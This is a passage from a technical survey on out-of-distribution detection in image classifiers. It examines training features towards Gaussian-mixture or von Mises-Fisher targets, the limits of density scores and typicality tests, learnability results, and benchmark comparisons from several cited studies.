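The sum is the implied density up to a constant factor. Maximizing $\log p_y$ can raise or lower this density at the training images, because it raises $f_y$ and lowers the other logits, all of which contribute to the sum. With two classes, a small gradient step on the logits increases the sum whenever the correct class has a probability above one half. Cross-entropy therefore leaves the implied density unspecified rather than steadily lowering it, and the argument only requires that it be unspecified.

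Using the Gaussian formula for class probabilities doesn't guarantee that a classifier's features will be Gaussian. For example, if two classes have target means (3, 0) and (−3, 0) and a variance of 1 in every direction, the vertical coordinate doesn't affect the class probabilities, so feature vectors at (3, 0) and (3, 50) get the same probabilities. Zhang, Lu and colleagues therefore add a likelihood term, which rewards features for having high density under the target. The log density at (3, 50) is 1,250 lower than at the class mean, so the term moves the vector back toward the mean during training.

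However, rewarding high density does not by itself make features match the chosen distribution, because the reward is greatest when every feature vector sits exactly on its class mean. Vectors that followed a 128-dimensional Gaussian with unit variance would have an average log density 64 lower than vectors at the mean. A likelihood term with a fixed target therefore favours clusters tighter than the target, and the final spread depends on the rest of the loss and on how long training lasts. Tighter clusters do not always improve OOD detection. *Don't Collapse Your Features* (2026) reports that centre loss, which pulls features towards their class centres, made detection worse.

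### Two encoders with the same fit

Suppose that training did produce an exact fit. Imagine a classifier for photographs of tomatoes and cucumbers, where all the tomatoes are red and all the cucumbers are green. Its encoder, the part of the network that computes the features, could work in at least two ways:

- Encoder A computes a single feature from the average colour, scaled so that tomatoes follow a Gaussian with mean 3 and variance 1, and cucumbers follow one with mean −3 and variance 1.
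- Encoder B computes the same number if the object has the outline of a tomato or a cucumber, and otherwise outputs 20.

The encoders give the same features for every ID photograph, so they have the same accuracy, feature distribution and value of any loss computed from the features. When both are given a photograph of a fire engine in average tomato red, encoder A puts it at 3, the centre of the tomato class, where the density is highest, while encoder B puts it at 20, where the density is practically zero. A density score flags the fire engine as out-of-distribution with B but not with A, and no test of the features on ID data can distinguish the two encoders.

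The same construction works for any network. It keeps the network's features on ID inputs and sends every other input to a class mean. The encoder that training finds depends on the architecture, the optimizer and any penalty on the weights. Reading only the colour is the easier solution here, so there is no reason to expect training to find B by default.

Something similar happens in real networks. In *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10's airplanes, cats and trucks and used dogs as the OOD class. The dogs' features largely overlapped with the cats' because the task didn't require the network to tell them apart. The Mahalanobis score had an AUROC of 53.7%, barely above chance.

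They also tried to separate this problem from poor scoring. For several ImageNet networks, they trained a linear classifier directly on ID and OOD features, which no real detector could do, and treated its error as the part that no score can remove. This error was over 5% on one set of unseen classes even for a very large vision transformer pretrained with DINOv2. A nonlinear classifier might do better, so this is an estimate rather than a strict limit. Much of the rest of the detection error came from irrelevant directions in feature space. Restricting the Mahalanobis score to the most useful directions raised AUROC by more than ten points on average, but finding those directions required OOD data, and the best ones for one OOD set worsened detection on others.

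Comparing a linear classifier with the Mahalanobis score gives a rough way to judge whether shaping is worth trying. If the classifier can separate a network's ID features from those of some plausible OOD images but the score can't, then the score fits the features badly and a better-shaped distribution may help. If even the linear classifier fails, the features probably lack the necessary information. Shaped training would then have to change what the network encodes, and a likelihood term on ID images doesn't specifically train it to do that.

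### Features that the labels don't require

Information loss is worst when all the training data come from one domain, such as X-rays or satellite images. Yang, Kar and colleagues (2025), in *Domain Feature Collapse*, consider a representation that keeps everything needed to predict the class labels and as little else as possible. They prove that it contains no information about the domain, because the domain is constant in training and so doesn't help to predict the class. In their example, a dinosaur classifier might accept the cartoon character Barney because it ignores that he is purple. *Beyond the Class Subspace* (2026) describes a related problem, in which the features of single-domain classifiers lose much of their effective dimension.

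The theorem concerns maximal compression, which real networks need not reach. To test practical cases, Yang and colleagues used 11 single-domain datasets and held out a third of the classes in each as same-domain OOD data. They compared a ResNet-50 fine-tuned on the remaining classes with a frozen DINOv2 network that had no training on the dataset at all. Their two-stage detector first rejects inputs that are far from the training data in the DINOv2 features, then scores the rest with the classifier's features. The average FPR95 with the KNN score, excluding one outlying dataset, was:

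| Features | Unseen classes, same domain | Other domains |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned ResNet-50 | 64.4% | 25.8% |
| Frozen DINOv2 | 79.7% | 0.9% |
| DINOv2 filter, then ResNet-50 | 64.3% | 2.5% |

The frozen network is almost perfect on other domains but poor on unseen classes, so keeping two sets of features works better than using either alone. The collapse in the classifier was far from complete, though. On the same ResNet-50, the Mahalanobis score did better on other domains (16.2%) than the energy score (41.4%), so the choice of score still mattered a good deal.

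### Whether density is the right score

The argument for shaped training also takes for granted that density is what a detector should measure. Le Lan and Dinh (2020), in *Perfect Density Models Cannot Guarantee Anomaly Detection*, object that density depends on how one expresses the data. Take a feature $u$ spread evenly between 0 and 1, so that every value has density 1, and replace it with $u^2$. The points that were at 0.1 and 0.9 now have densities of 5 and 0.56, although nothing about the images has changed. In general, an invertible map $f$ divides the density by the factor by which it stretches the volume around a point:

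$$p_{f(X)}(f(x)) = p_X(x)\left|\det \frac{\partial f}{\partial x}(x)\right|^{-1}$$

Even if a network's features follow the chosen distribution exactly, the network can still give a normal input the density of an outlier. Le Lan and Dinh prove that, for any strictly positive density on a convex space of two or more dimensions and any two interior points, some continuous invertible map swaps the points, and therefore their densities, but leaves the overall distribution unchanged. Their construction first maps the distribution to a uniform one on a cube. It then rotates the contents of a ball centred on the midpoint of the two points, by 180 degrees at the radius where the points lie and by ever smaller angles towards the edge. The rotation preserves volume, so the distribution stays uniform. Undoing the first map restores the original distribution, with the two points exchanged.

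One reply is that such maps are contrived, because the theorem proves only that they exist, not that training finds them. Le Lan and Dinh suggest dividing the ID density by a background density. Re-expressing the data changes both densities by the same factor, so their ratio stays the same. The relative Mahalanobis score is a ratio of this kind. This approach requires an explicit guess about how OOD inputs are distributed.

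Even with the features fixed, a density that fits the ID data better can be worse at detecting OOD inputs. In an example from Li and colleagues, ID values follow a Gaussian with mean 0, OOD values follow one with mean 2, and both have variance 1. Scoring with the true ID density gives an AUROC of 85.5%. Scoring with a Gaussian whose mean is far below zero gives 92.1%, because it assigns higher density to smaller values, which is the right ordering for this OOD distribution. Li and colleagues saw the same effect on the ImageNet features of a ResNet-50. As they moved the covariances of a fitted Gaussian mixture towards the identity matrix, the mixture fitted the ID features less well and detection steadily improved.

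A different objection comes from Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2019), in *Detecting Out-of-Distribution Inputs to Deep Generative Models Using Typicality*. In high dimensions, the points of highest density are not the ones that a distribution normally produces. For a Gaussian with 1,024 dimensions and unit variance, the density at the mean is about $10^{222}$ times the density at a distance of 32, yet practically all samples lie near that distance, because the volume there is so much larger. Nalisnick and colleagues therefore flag inputs whose density is unusually high as well as those whose density is unusually low. Their test accepts a single input $x$ if

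$$\left|-\log p(x) - H\right| \leq \epsilon$$

where $H$ is the average of $-\log p$ over the training data and $\epsilon$ comes from resampling held-out ID data. For the Gaussian above, the left side is 512 at the mean and usually around 20 for a real sample. The test also works on batches of inputs, and it caught several OOD datasets to which generative models had assigned high density. Results for the same pair of datasets varied drastically between models, however.

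The test would detect an encoder that maps OOD inputs to the exact centre of a class in 1,024 dimensions, but not one that scatters them over the same shell as the ID features.

Zhang, Goldstein and Ranganath (2021), in *Understanding Failures in Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Generative Models*, defend density against this objection. They argue that a house number would never appear among CIFAR-10 images, so its true density should be zero, and a model that gives it a high density has estimated the density badly. *Further Analysis of Outlier Detection with Deep Generative Models* (2020), however, reports that a generalized typicality test works well with the same models, so the failure of plain density is not clear evidence of a bad estimate. Le Lan and Dinh add that even slight Gaussian noise on the images makes every density positive. In shaped training this is unavoidable, because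 a Gaussian or vMF target has positive density everywhere, so no threshold can accept all possible ID features and still reject anything.

### Which inputs are detectable at all

Zhang, Goldstein and Ranganath also prove that no score can beat chance against every OOD distribution, even if it uses the exact ID density. For example, if the ID data follow a two-dimensional standard Gaussian, moving every point to the positive horizontal axis while keeping its distance from the mean produces a different distribution. The moved points have the same distribution of densities under the ID Gaussian as the original points, so a density score has an AUROC of 50%. Any claim that a detector works must therefore restrict the OOD inputs it covers.

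Garov and Chaudhuri (2025), in *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection*, ask which restrictions are sufficient to make detection learnable. They call detection learnable if an algorithm that receives only ID samples can get arbitrarily close to the lowest possible error. In the stronger, uniform version, one can state in advance how many samples are enough.

OOD detection is learnable if every OOD input is more than a known distance $\tau$ from every possible ID input. The detector then accepts any input within $\tau$ of a training sample, which is close to using a KNN score with $k = 1$. It never accepts an OOD input, and it rejects fewer ID inputs as the training set grows. If the ID region also has a known maximum size, detection is uniformly learnable. It isn't enough that ID and OOD inputs never coincide, because any finite training set is compatible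 with infinitely many pairs of ID and OOD distributions, and a detector that is safe against all of them has to reject too many ID inputs.

Near-OOD detection is also learnable if OOD inputs never coincide with ID inputs and the ID density is Hölder continuous with known constants, which limits how much the density can change over a given distance. The ID density must then be low close to any OOD input, so a detector can estimate the density and accept only regions where it is high enough. This is the best theoretical support for density scores, but the conditions have to hold in the space where the detector works. Photographs of tomatoes and fire engines never coincide, but Encoder A gives them the same features. Shaped training can make the feature density smooth, but it can't by itself ensure that ID and OOD inputs get different features.

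### Constraining the implied density

One alternative is to constrain the density that the logits imply, without choosing a distribution for the features. Huang, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Density-driven Regularization for Out-of-distribution Detection*, note that if $e^{f_y(x)}$ is proportional to the joint density of image and class, then adding it up over all images must give the class frequencies. Their density-consistency term compares two shares in every training batch:

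$$\frac{\sum_i e^{f_y(x_i)}}{\sum_i \sum_k e^{f_k(x_i)}} \approx \frac{n_y}{N}$$

Here $n_y$ of the $N$ images in the batch belong to class $y$. The loss penalizes any difference too large to be sampling noise under a chi-squared test at the 5% level. A second, contrastive term lowers the implied density of distorted training images and random noise.

The derivation has a gap because it replaces a sum over all possible images with an average over training images, which would be valid only if the training images were spread evenly. One condition per class is also far too little to determine a density over images. The method still did well on most of the OOD sets. On a WideResNet trained on CIFAR-100, the average FPR95 over 11 OOD sets fell from 77.0% to 41.6% with the consistency term and to 13.4% with both terms.

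The exception was CIFAR-10, the set most like the training data. Its FPR95 rose from 77.9% with the energy score to 88.5% with both terms, and it also rose on the other two networks tested. Training a network to assign low density to distorted images and noise evidently doesn't teach it to recognise unfamiliar animals and vehicles.

### Artificial outliers

Methods that generate artificial outliers also differ in whether they assume a feature distribution. VOS (virtual outlier synthesis, 2022) fits a Gaussian to the features of each class, samples artificial outliers from the low-density edges and trains the network to separate them from ID features. If the features aren't Gaussian, some of these samples may land where ID features are common. NPOS (non-parametric outlier synthesis, 2023) doesn't assume a Gaussian. It finds training features that are far from their neighbours and samples around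 them. *BootOOD* (2025) relies on neural collapse, the tendency of features within a class to converge to a single point late in training. It trains the network until the features are close to that state, then pushes artificial outliers towards shorter lengths and towards directions that no class uses.

In a CIFAR-10 comparison by Zhang, Lu and colleagues, VOS had an average FPR95 of 28.9%. This was better than the energy score on an ordinary network (36.9%) but about the same as KNN (29.2%). On CIFAR-100, the figures were 64.2% for VOS, 70.7% for the energy score and 64.6% for KNN.

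Sampling outliers in feature space also can't fix an encoder that maps OOD images onto a class. Encoder A puts the fire engine at the centre of the tomato class, where neither VOS nor NPOS would place an outlier. *Dense Out-of-Distribution Detection by Robust Learning on Synthetic Negative Data* (2024) recommends training on real or generated negative images in such cases. These images pass through the encoder, so training on them can change what it encodes.

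The benefit depends on the choice of negative examples. Li and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 to distinguish keyboards from porcupines, with cups and skyscrapers as examples of a third class, "OOD". The network then recognised bottles and cans as OOD, but not hamsters or mice.

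## Training features towards a Gaussian mixture

The simplest target distribution for a classifier's features is a Gaussian mixture with one Gaussian per class. Wan, Zhong and colleagues introduced a loss that trains a network towards this mixture in *Rethinking Feature Distribution for Loss Functions in Image Classification* (2018). They wanted to improve accuracy and detect adversarial examples, which are images altered slightly to make a classifier fail. Later methods for OOD detection use similar losses.

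### The Gaussian mixture loss

An ordinary classifier computes its logits with a linear layer. The Gaussian mixture loss instead keeps a mean $\mu_k$ and a covariance $\Sigma_k$ for each class $k$, and gets the class probabilities from Bayes' rule:

$$p(k \mid z) = \frac{\pi_k\, \mathcal{N}(z; \mu_k, \Sigma_k)}{\sum_j \pi_j\, \mathcal{N}(z; \mu_j, \Sigma_j)}$$

Here $\mathcal{N}(z; \mu_k, \Sigma_k)$ is the Gaussian density at the features $z$, and $\pi_k$ is the frequency of class $k$. For a training image of class $y$, the loss is

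$$L = -\log p(y \mid z) - \lambda \log \mathcal{N}(z; \mu_y, \Sigma_y)$$

The classification loss, $-\log p(y \mid z)$, is ordinary cross-entropy applied to these probabilities. The total loss adds the likelihood term, weighted by $\lambda$. Gradient descent adjusts the encoder, the means and the covariances together. Wan and colleagues used diagonal covariances, equal class frequencies and $\lambda = 0.1$.

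Features can lie far from their class means even when the class probabilities are good. Suppose there is one feature, the two class means are 0 and 10, and both variances are 1. If an image of the first class has a feature value of 4, its squared distances to the two means are 16 and 36. The classification loss is $\log(1 + e^{-18}/e^{-8})$, or about 0.00005, because a value of 4 is far more likely under the first class's Gaussian than under the second's. Yet a Gaussian produces a value at least four standard deviations from its mean only about once in 16,000 draws. The negative log-likelihood under the first class's Gaussian is much larger than the classification loss, at $16/2 = 8$ without the constant.

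| Feature value | Classification loss | Negative log-likelihood |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.00005 | 8 |
| 0 | about $10^{-22}$ | 0 |
| −40 | about $10^{-195}$ | 800 |

The classification loss is lowest at −40, far from both classes, because it depends only on how much closer the feature is to its own class mean than to the other. In *Deep Linear Discriminant Analysis Revisited*, Tezekbayev, Takhanov and colleagues (2026) report the same problem in trained networks with one Gaussian per class. Cross-entropy gave excellent accuracy, but the learned Gaussian parameters did not describe the features.

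At a feature value of 4, the slope of the classification loss is about 0.0005, while the slope of the likelihood term is 0.4 even after multiplying by $\lambda = 0.1$. A small $\lambda$ is therefore enough. The classification loss has the larger effect early in training, when the network misclassifies many images, and the likelihood term has the larger effect as accuracy on the training images approaches 100%.

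Wan and colleagues also added a margin by multiplying the squared distance to the correct class mean by $1 + \alpha$ in the classification loss during training. A feature then has to be clearly closer to its own mean to get a low loss. In the example, setting $\alpha = 1$ raises the loss for a feature at 4 from 0.00005 to 0.13. The margin can't replace the likelihood term, though, because the classification loss with $\alpha = 1$ is lowest at −10, ten standard deviations from the class mean. They used smaller margins for datasets with more classes, from 1.0 for ten handwritten digits down to 0.01 for ImageNet.

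The loss reduced the classification error of a 110-layer ResNet on CIFAR-10 from 6.4% to 5.0%, and that of a 101-layer ResNet on ImageNet from 23.5% to 22.7%. Thresholding the feature density also separated adversarial digits from normal ones. At the threshold that misclassified the same fraction of each, the error rate was 3.1%, compared with 37.7% for a standard network scored by its top logit. However, adversarial digits are altered ID images, so this result is only weak evidence of how well the method detects images from unfamiliar classes.

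### Centre loss as a special case

Centre loss, which is older than the Gaussian mixture loss, has the formula

$$L_C = \tfrac{1}{2} \sum_i \|z_i - \mu_{y_i}\|^2$$

Wan and colleagues show that if every covariance is the identity matrix, the likelihood term summed over the training images equals the centre loss $L_C$ plus a constant. *Angular Learning* (2019) explains that centre loss alone would be lowest if the network mapped every image to the same point, so practitioners add it to the usual softmax cross-entropy, which keeps the classes apart.

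When softmax loss is combined with centre loss, the softmax logits depend on inner products between features and class weights, while centre loss depends on Euclidean distances. A network can therefore have a low softmax loss without having the Gaussian class probabilities that the distances imply. In the Gaussian mixture loss, both terms use the same distances. On the adversarial digits, centre loss had an error rate of 10.2%, between those of the other two methods. The mixture loss also used a margin of $\alpha = 1$ in that test, so its advantage over centre loss may come partly from the margin.

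The evidence that centre loss harms OOD detection is weaker than it first appears. In *Don't Collapse Your Features*, adding centre loss to a CIFAR-10 network raised accuracy from 93.1% to 93.4% and lowered the average AUROC from 94.8% to 93.7%. Each figure comes from a single training run. With centre loss, the AUROC had a standard deviation of 0.85 points over five runs, so the drop could be largely chance. The detector also learned from real house-number images, and house numbers were one of its three OOD test sets.

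### When the encoder can change its own likelihood

Fitting a Gaussian by maximum likelihood is safe when the data are fixed. But in shaped training the encoder produces the data, so training can raise the likelihood by changing the features instead of improving the fit.

A derivation in Lee, Yu and Yu (2020), in *Multi-Class Data Description for Out-of-distribution Detection*, helps to explain why the likelihood term favours clusters tighter than its target. They obtain the term from the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which is zero only if two distributions are identical. For class features with distribution $q$,

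$$\text{KL}(q \,\|\, \mathcal{N}) = -H(q) - \mathbb{E}_q[\log \mathcal{N}(z)]$$

where the entropy $H(q)$ measures how spread out the features are. They treat the entropy as a constant and drop it, which leaves the likelihood term. But the entropy is constant only for fixed features. An encoder can lower it by squeezing a class together, and the dropped term is what would have penalized this.

Learned covariances add a problem of scale. Multiplying every feature and mean by $c$, and every covariance by $c^2$, leaves all Mahalanobis distances and class probabilities unchanged but adds $d \log c$ to the negative log-likelihood, where $d$ is the number of features. With 512 features, halving the scale lowers the negative log-likelihood by 355 for every image. The likelihood term can therefore fall without limit as the features shrink to a point. Wan and colleagues chose diagonal covariances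 partly because full matrices could become singular during training, but a diagonal matrix can also shrink to zero.

Classes can also merge, depending on which likelihood the loss uses. The joint likelihood of features and label splits into two parts:

$$\log p(z, y) = \log p(y \mid z) + \log p(z)$$

Take $K$ equally common classes with the same covariance, and suppose that every feature vector lies on its class mean. If the encoder moves the classes from well-separated positions to a single point, $\log p(y \mid z)$ falls by $\log K$ because the classes become indistinguishable, but $\log p(z)$ rises by $\log K$ because all $K$ Gaussians overlap. These changes cancel, so the joint likelihood does not favor keeping the classes apart.

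Bolatov, Tezekbayev and Assylbekov (2026), in *Simplex Deep Linear Discriminant Analysis*, observed this on artificial data from three Gaussian classes. They trained a small network, the class means and a shared covariance to maximize the joint likelihood. Two of the classes merged, the determinant of the covariance fell to about $3 \times 10^{-10}$, and test accuracy was 66.6%, about what a classifier would get if it couldn't distinguish two of three equally common classes. They then replaced the learned means and covariance with moving averages computed from the training batches. Two classes still merged, and test accuracy was again 66.6%.

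The 2018 loss is safer against merging because its likelihood term uses only the density of the correct class. That density doesn't increase when other classes move to the same place, so merging still raises the total loss. Tezekbayev and colleagues instead keep the joint likelihood and add a penalty on the mixture density to discourage regions where several classes are likely at once. Their networks matched the accuracy of softmax classifiers on standard image benchmarks.

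### Constraints on the means and the spread

Setting a minimum spread is one way to prevent the features from shrinking without limit. Lee and colleagues give each class a Gaussian with the same standard deviation $\sigma_k$ in every direction and require $\sigma_k \geq 1$. They did this to make the distance in their loss behave like a proper metric, but the constraint also removes the reward for shrinking the scale indefinitely. Features can still gather more tightly around their means than samples from the Gaussian would.

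Bolatov and colleagues instead fix the means at the corners of a regular simplex, the generalization of an equilateral triangle, so that every pair is 6 units apart. All classes share one learned variance $\sigma^2$, equal in every direction. Accuracy on the artificial data rose to 99.4%. On CIFAR-100, a pretrained ResNet-50 reached 80.5% with this method and 80.9% with softmax. More flexible covariances did not help. A smaller network on CIFAR-100 reached 65.2% with the single variance and 59.6% with a full covariance matrix.

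Fixed means can't merge, but the likelihood can still grow without limit as $\sigma^2$ approaches zero if the encoder maps every training image exactly to its class mean. This may not harm classification, but when the likelihood is used as a density score, a tiny variance estimated on training images can make ordinary test images look like outliers.

A third option is to fix the covariances and change the likelihood term. In *Shaping Deep Feature Space towards Gaussian Mixture for Visual Classification*, Wan, Chen and colleagues (2020) set every covariance to the identity matrix and considered rewarding the density of the whole mixture, $p(z)$. They found that this either collapses the features to the origin or expands them towards infinity, depending on $\lambda$. This follows from the cancellation above, because merging all the classes raises the classification loss by $\log K$ and lowers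 the weighted likelihood term by $\lambda \log K$. The classes collapse if $\lambda$ is above 1 and keep moving apart if it is below 1.

To avoid both outcomes, they replaced $\log p(z)$ with a lower bound, which gives the penalty

$$\frac{1}{K} \sum_k \|z - \mu_k\|^2$$

This limits the scale, because moving the means apart now increases the penalty. However, it no longer pulls features towards their own class, because the average squared distance to all the means is smallest at their centre. In the example with means 0 and 10, the penalty is 26 at a feature value of 4 but 50 at the correct class mean. Only the classification loss and the margin keep features near their own class.

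Wan and colleagues also show that the class means are equally far apart at the optimum, but their proof assumes that the features already follow the target Gaussians. For ten classes and $\lambda = 0.1$, their formula implies a distance of about 2.7 standard deviations between any two means. Even the best classifier would misclassify about 9% of the points from two Gaussians that close together, and the error would be much higher with ten classes. Their CIFAR-10 networks had test error rates of 5% to 7%, so the features probably formed tighter clusters than the target or had means further apart than the formula implies.

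### Gaussian training for OOD detection

Lee and colleagues designed their method, Deep-MCDD, specifically for OOD detection. Its distance from an input to class $k$ is the negative log density without the constant:

$$D_k(x) = \frac{\|z - \mu_k\|^2}{2\sigma_k^2} + d \log \sigma_k$$

The loss is a weighted cross-entropy plus $D_y$, the distance to the correct class. The logit for class $k$ is $-D_k$ plus a learned bias. At test time, the score is the negative distance to the nearest class, so the detector uses the same Gaussians as the classifier.

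Deep-MCDD had a higher AUROC than the Mahalanobis score on the last-layer features of a softmax network in 16 of 18 cases, which covered two architectures, three ID datasets and three OOD sets per ID dataset. The largest gain was from 67.5% to 85.0%, for a DenseNet trained on CIFAR-100 and tested on LSUN scenes. Both exceptions were for networks trained on CIFAR-10 and tested on house numbers.

These tests did not include CIFAR-10 against CIFAR-100. Lee and colleagues also trained small networks on non-image data and on handwritten digits, leaving out one class at a time as OOD. Deep-MCDD beat the Mahalanobis score for all ten digits. But on DriveDiagnosis, a dataset with 48 measurements per example, the ordinary network with the Mahalanobis score did better for six of the eleven held-out classes. In Deep-MCDD's worst case, its AUROC was 62.8%, compared with 84.7% for the Mahalanobis score.

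*Conditional Gaussian Distribution Learning for Open Set Recognition* (2020) describes a related method that adds a second test. A decoder reconstructs the image from its features, and the detector rejects an input if it fits none of the class Gaussians or if the reconstruction error is too large. The reconstruction test could catch some OOD images whose features fall in the middle of a class, because the decoder would probably produce an ordinary member of that class instead of the input.

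### Mahalanobis-aware training

Mclaughlin, Matterer and Yee (2023), in *Mahalanobis-Aware Training for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, give a recipe that adds a Mahalanobis-based loss to ordinary training:

1. Run a batch of training images through the network and compute both the usual logits and the features $z$.
2. Estimate the class means and the shared covariance from the batch, using a shrinkage estimator for the covariance.
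3. Update moving averages of the means and the covariance with these estimates.
4. Compute the squared Mahalanobis distance $\text{MD}_k(z)$ from each feature vector to every class mean, and convert the distances to class probabilities.
5. Minimize $(1-w)L_{\text{base}} + wL_{\text{maha}}$, where $L_{\text{base}}$ is the cross-entropy of the usual logits, $L_{\text{maha}}$ is the cross-entropy of the Mahalanobis probabilities, and $w$ is a weight between 0 and 1.
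6. After training, score inputs with the relative Mahalanobis score.

The correct formula for the probabilities in step 4 is

$$P(k \mid x) = \frac{\pi_k \exp\left(-\tfrac{1}{2}\text{MD}_k(z)\right)}{\sum_j \pi_j \exp\left(-\tfrac{1}{2}\text{MD}_j(z)\right)}$$

The frequencies $\pi_k$ cancel if the classes are equally common, as in CIFAR-10. The formula printed in the paper, $\exp(\text{MD}_k)/\exp(\sum_j \text{MD}_j)$, omits the minus signs and puts the sum inside the exponential. For squared distances of 16 and 36, this formula gives the more distant class the larger value, and the two values sum to almost 0 instead of 1. It must be a misprint, since the paper describes the calculation as Bayes' rule.

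Shrinkage is necessary because a batch usually has fewer images than the network has features. A batch of 128 images can show variation in at most 128 directions. With 512 features, at least 384 directions then appear to have no variance at all, and the covariance matrix has no inverse. A shrinkage estimator mixes the batch covariance $S$ with a multiple of the identity matrix:

$$\hat\Sigma = (1-\rho) S + \rho\, v I$$

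where $v$ is the average variance across directions. If $\rho$ is 0.1, a direction with no variance in the batch gets a tenth of the average variance. The Ledoit-Wolf method, which Mclaughlin and colleagues use, calculates a suitable $\rho$ from the data.

The moving average reduces the remaining noise by combining many batches, with $\bar\Sigma_t = \beta \bar\Sigma_{t-1} + (1-\beta)\hat\Sigma_t$. At $\beta = 0.9$, which Bolatov and colleagues give as an example, the latest seven batches carry about half the weight. With a higher $\beta$, the average covers more images but includes features from an older version of the encoder. Mclaughlin and colleagues don't report the $\beta$ they used.

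Moving averages did not prevent collapse in the experiment by Bolatov and colleagues, but that experiment maximized a likelihood, and Mahalanobis-aware training has no likelihood term. Since the covariance follows the features, shrinking all the features leaves the Mahalanobis distances and the loss nearly unchanged. For the same reason, the average squared distance to the correct class mean stays close to the number of features. The main way to reduce the Mahalanobis loss is therefore to move the classes further apart relative to their spread.

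This also means that the loss doesn't directly require the features to be Gaussian. Mclaughlin and colleagues report that the Mahalanobis loss raises the Gaussian log-likelihood of the training features, as they intended. But log-likelihood also rises when the features get smaller, so the increase doesn't show that their distribution is closer to Gaussian in shape.

Their experiment used a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10, with CIFAR-100 as the near-OOD set. The far-OOD average covers a dataset of house numbers, Textures, and three datasets of mostly scene images.

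| Training and score | Far-OOD FPR95 | Far-OOD AUROC | Near-OOD FPR95 | Near-OOD AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard, energy | 40.97% | 89.10% | 51.30% | 86.24% |
| Standard, KNN | 37.10% | 94.47% | 52.31% | 89.67% |
| Standard, ViM | 27.50% | 95.66% | 55.25% | 87.66% |
| Standard, relative Mahalanobis | 36.58% | 93.80% | 51.54% | 89.01% |
| Mahalanobis-aware, relative Mahalanobis | 17.79% | 96.76% | 49.53% | 90.43% |

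The two rows with the relative Mahalanobis score differ only in how the network was trained. Training towards a Gaussian mixture reduced far-OOD FPR95 from 36.58% to 17.79%, but near-OOD FPR95 only from 51.54% to 49.53%. Accuracy dropped slightly, from 95.2% to 94.7%. Using ViM instead of the relative score on the standard network gives about half of the far-OOD improvement without retraining, but worsens near-OOD detection.

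Another reason for caution about the far-OOD gain is that the new loss may partly have repaired a weakness of the relative score. That score can be much worse than the plain Mahalanobis score on far-OOD images, as it was for the ImageNet ResNet-50 discussed earlier, and Mclaughlin and colleagues did not test the plain score. Their comparison also does not include Müller and Hein's length rescaling, which needs no retraining either but came later.

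The study is only two pages long. It uses one architecture and one ID dataset, and it reports no measure of variation between training runs. The authors did find that the method beat the standard network over a range of weights $w$, and they left larger datasets to future work.

### Larger studies since 2025

Larger tests of Gaussian targets have mostly not measured out-of-distribution detection. Bolatov and colleagues trained networks on up to 100 image classes and, with the language model BERT, on 151 classes of text, but they reported only accuracy. On the text task, accuracy was 87.1% with softmax and 88.1% with Gaussian targets. *LeJEPA* (2025) uses random projections to train a network's features towards a single Gaussian, without labels. No study from 2025 or 2026 seems to repeat the comparison by Mclaughlin and colleagues on ImageNet.

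Some recent work on OOD detection keeps the class means and covariances but drops the assumption that the features are Gaussian. *Geometrically Constrained Outlier Synthesis* (Karzanov and Detyniecki, 2026) argues that the Gaussians in VOS are too simple to describe real outliers. Its method estimates means and covariances from a rolling store of recent features for each class, then generates artificial outliers by moving away from a class mean in directions where the features vary little. The outliers' Mahalanobis distances lie between the 95th and 99th percentiles of those measured on held-out ID images. Because these percentiles come from the data rather than from a Gaussian formula, the method still works if the features have heavier tails than a Gaussian.

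The loss in their main version separates ID features from the artificial outliers by energy. They also tested a variant whose loss uses Mahalanobis distance. It penalizes an ID feature unless the feature is closer to its own class, by at least a set margin, than the outlier is to its nearest class. This trains the distances to be useful for detection without requiring the features to follow any particular distribution.

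## Training features towards class clusters on a sphere

Rescaling every feature vector to length one stops the encoder from raising the likelihood by shrinking all its features, or lowering the classification loss by moving them far from the origin, as it can in Gaussian training. The natural target is then a mixture of von Mises-Fisher (vMF) distributions, with one cluster of directions per class. Several OOD detection methods train towards such clusters, although their loss is less closely related to the vMF distribution than their descriptions suggest.

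### Directions without lengths

A vMF distribution has only two parameters, a mean direction $\mu$ and a concentration $\kappa$. A full Gaussian covariance matrix for 128 features has 8,256 distinct entries. In *Your Classifier Can Be Secretly a Likelihood-Based OOD Detector*, Burapacheep and Li (2024) cite the computation and instability involved in estimating such matrices as a reason to prefer the vMF. However, a vMF cluster spreads equally in every direction around its mean, so it can't represent a class that varies more along some directions than others.

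Using only directions also stops feature length from distorting distances. Ming and colleagues point out that ID features tend to be longer than OOD features, so two ID features can be farther from each other than from an OOD feature. Suppose two ID vectors point the same way and have lengths 10 and 20, and an OOD vector of length 5 points 60 degrees away. The shorter ID vector is 10 units from the longer one but only 8.7 from the OOD vector. After rescaling all three vectors to length 1, these distances are 0 and 1.

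The length of a feature vector can still be informative. *von Mises–Fisher Loss* (Scott, Gallagher and Mozer, 2021) trained networks with a loss that depends only on direction, then examined the lengths before rescaling. The lengths separated correct from incorrect predictions with an AUROC of 0.90 on CIFAR-10 and 0.84 on CIFAR-100, so a detector that uses only directions discards some evidence of ambiguity. Working on the sphere had little effect on accuracy, which was 94.0% on CIFAR-10 and 70.6% on CIFAR-100, compared with 94.1% and 69.2% for an ordinary softmax.

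### From the vMF mixture to a softmax

Suppose that all $C$ classes are equally common and that each follows a vMF distribution with its own mean direction but the same concentration. Bayes' rule gives the probability that a feature vector $z$ belongs to class $c$:

$$p(c \mid z) = \frac{Z_d(\kappa)\exp(\kappa \mu_c^\top z)}{\sum_j Z_d(\kappa)\exp(\kappa \mu_j^\top z)} = \frac{\exp(\mu_c^\top z/\tau)}{\sum_j \exp(\mu_j^\top z/\tau)}, \qquad \tau = \frac{1}{\kappa}$$

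The normalizing constant $Z_d(\kappa)$ is the same in every term, so it cancels, leaving a softmax whose logits are cosines divided by a temperature $\tau$. The mean direction $\mu_c$ is the prototype of the class, the vector that represents its centre.

This is also a special case of the Gaussian mixture classifier. For vectors of length one, $\|z-\mu\|^2 = 2 - 2\mu^\top z$, so Gaussians with variance $1/\kappa$ in every direction and means on the sphere give the same class probabilities.

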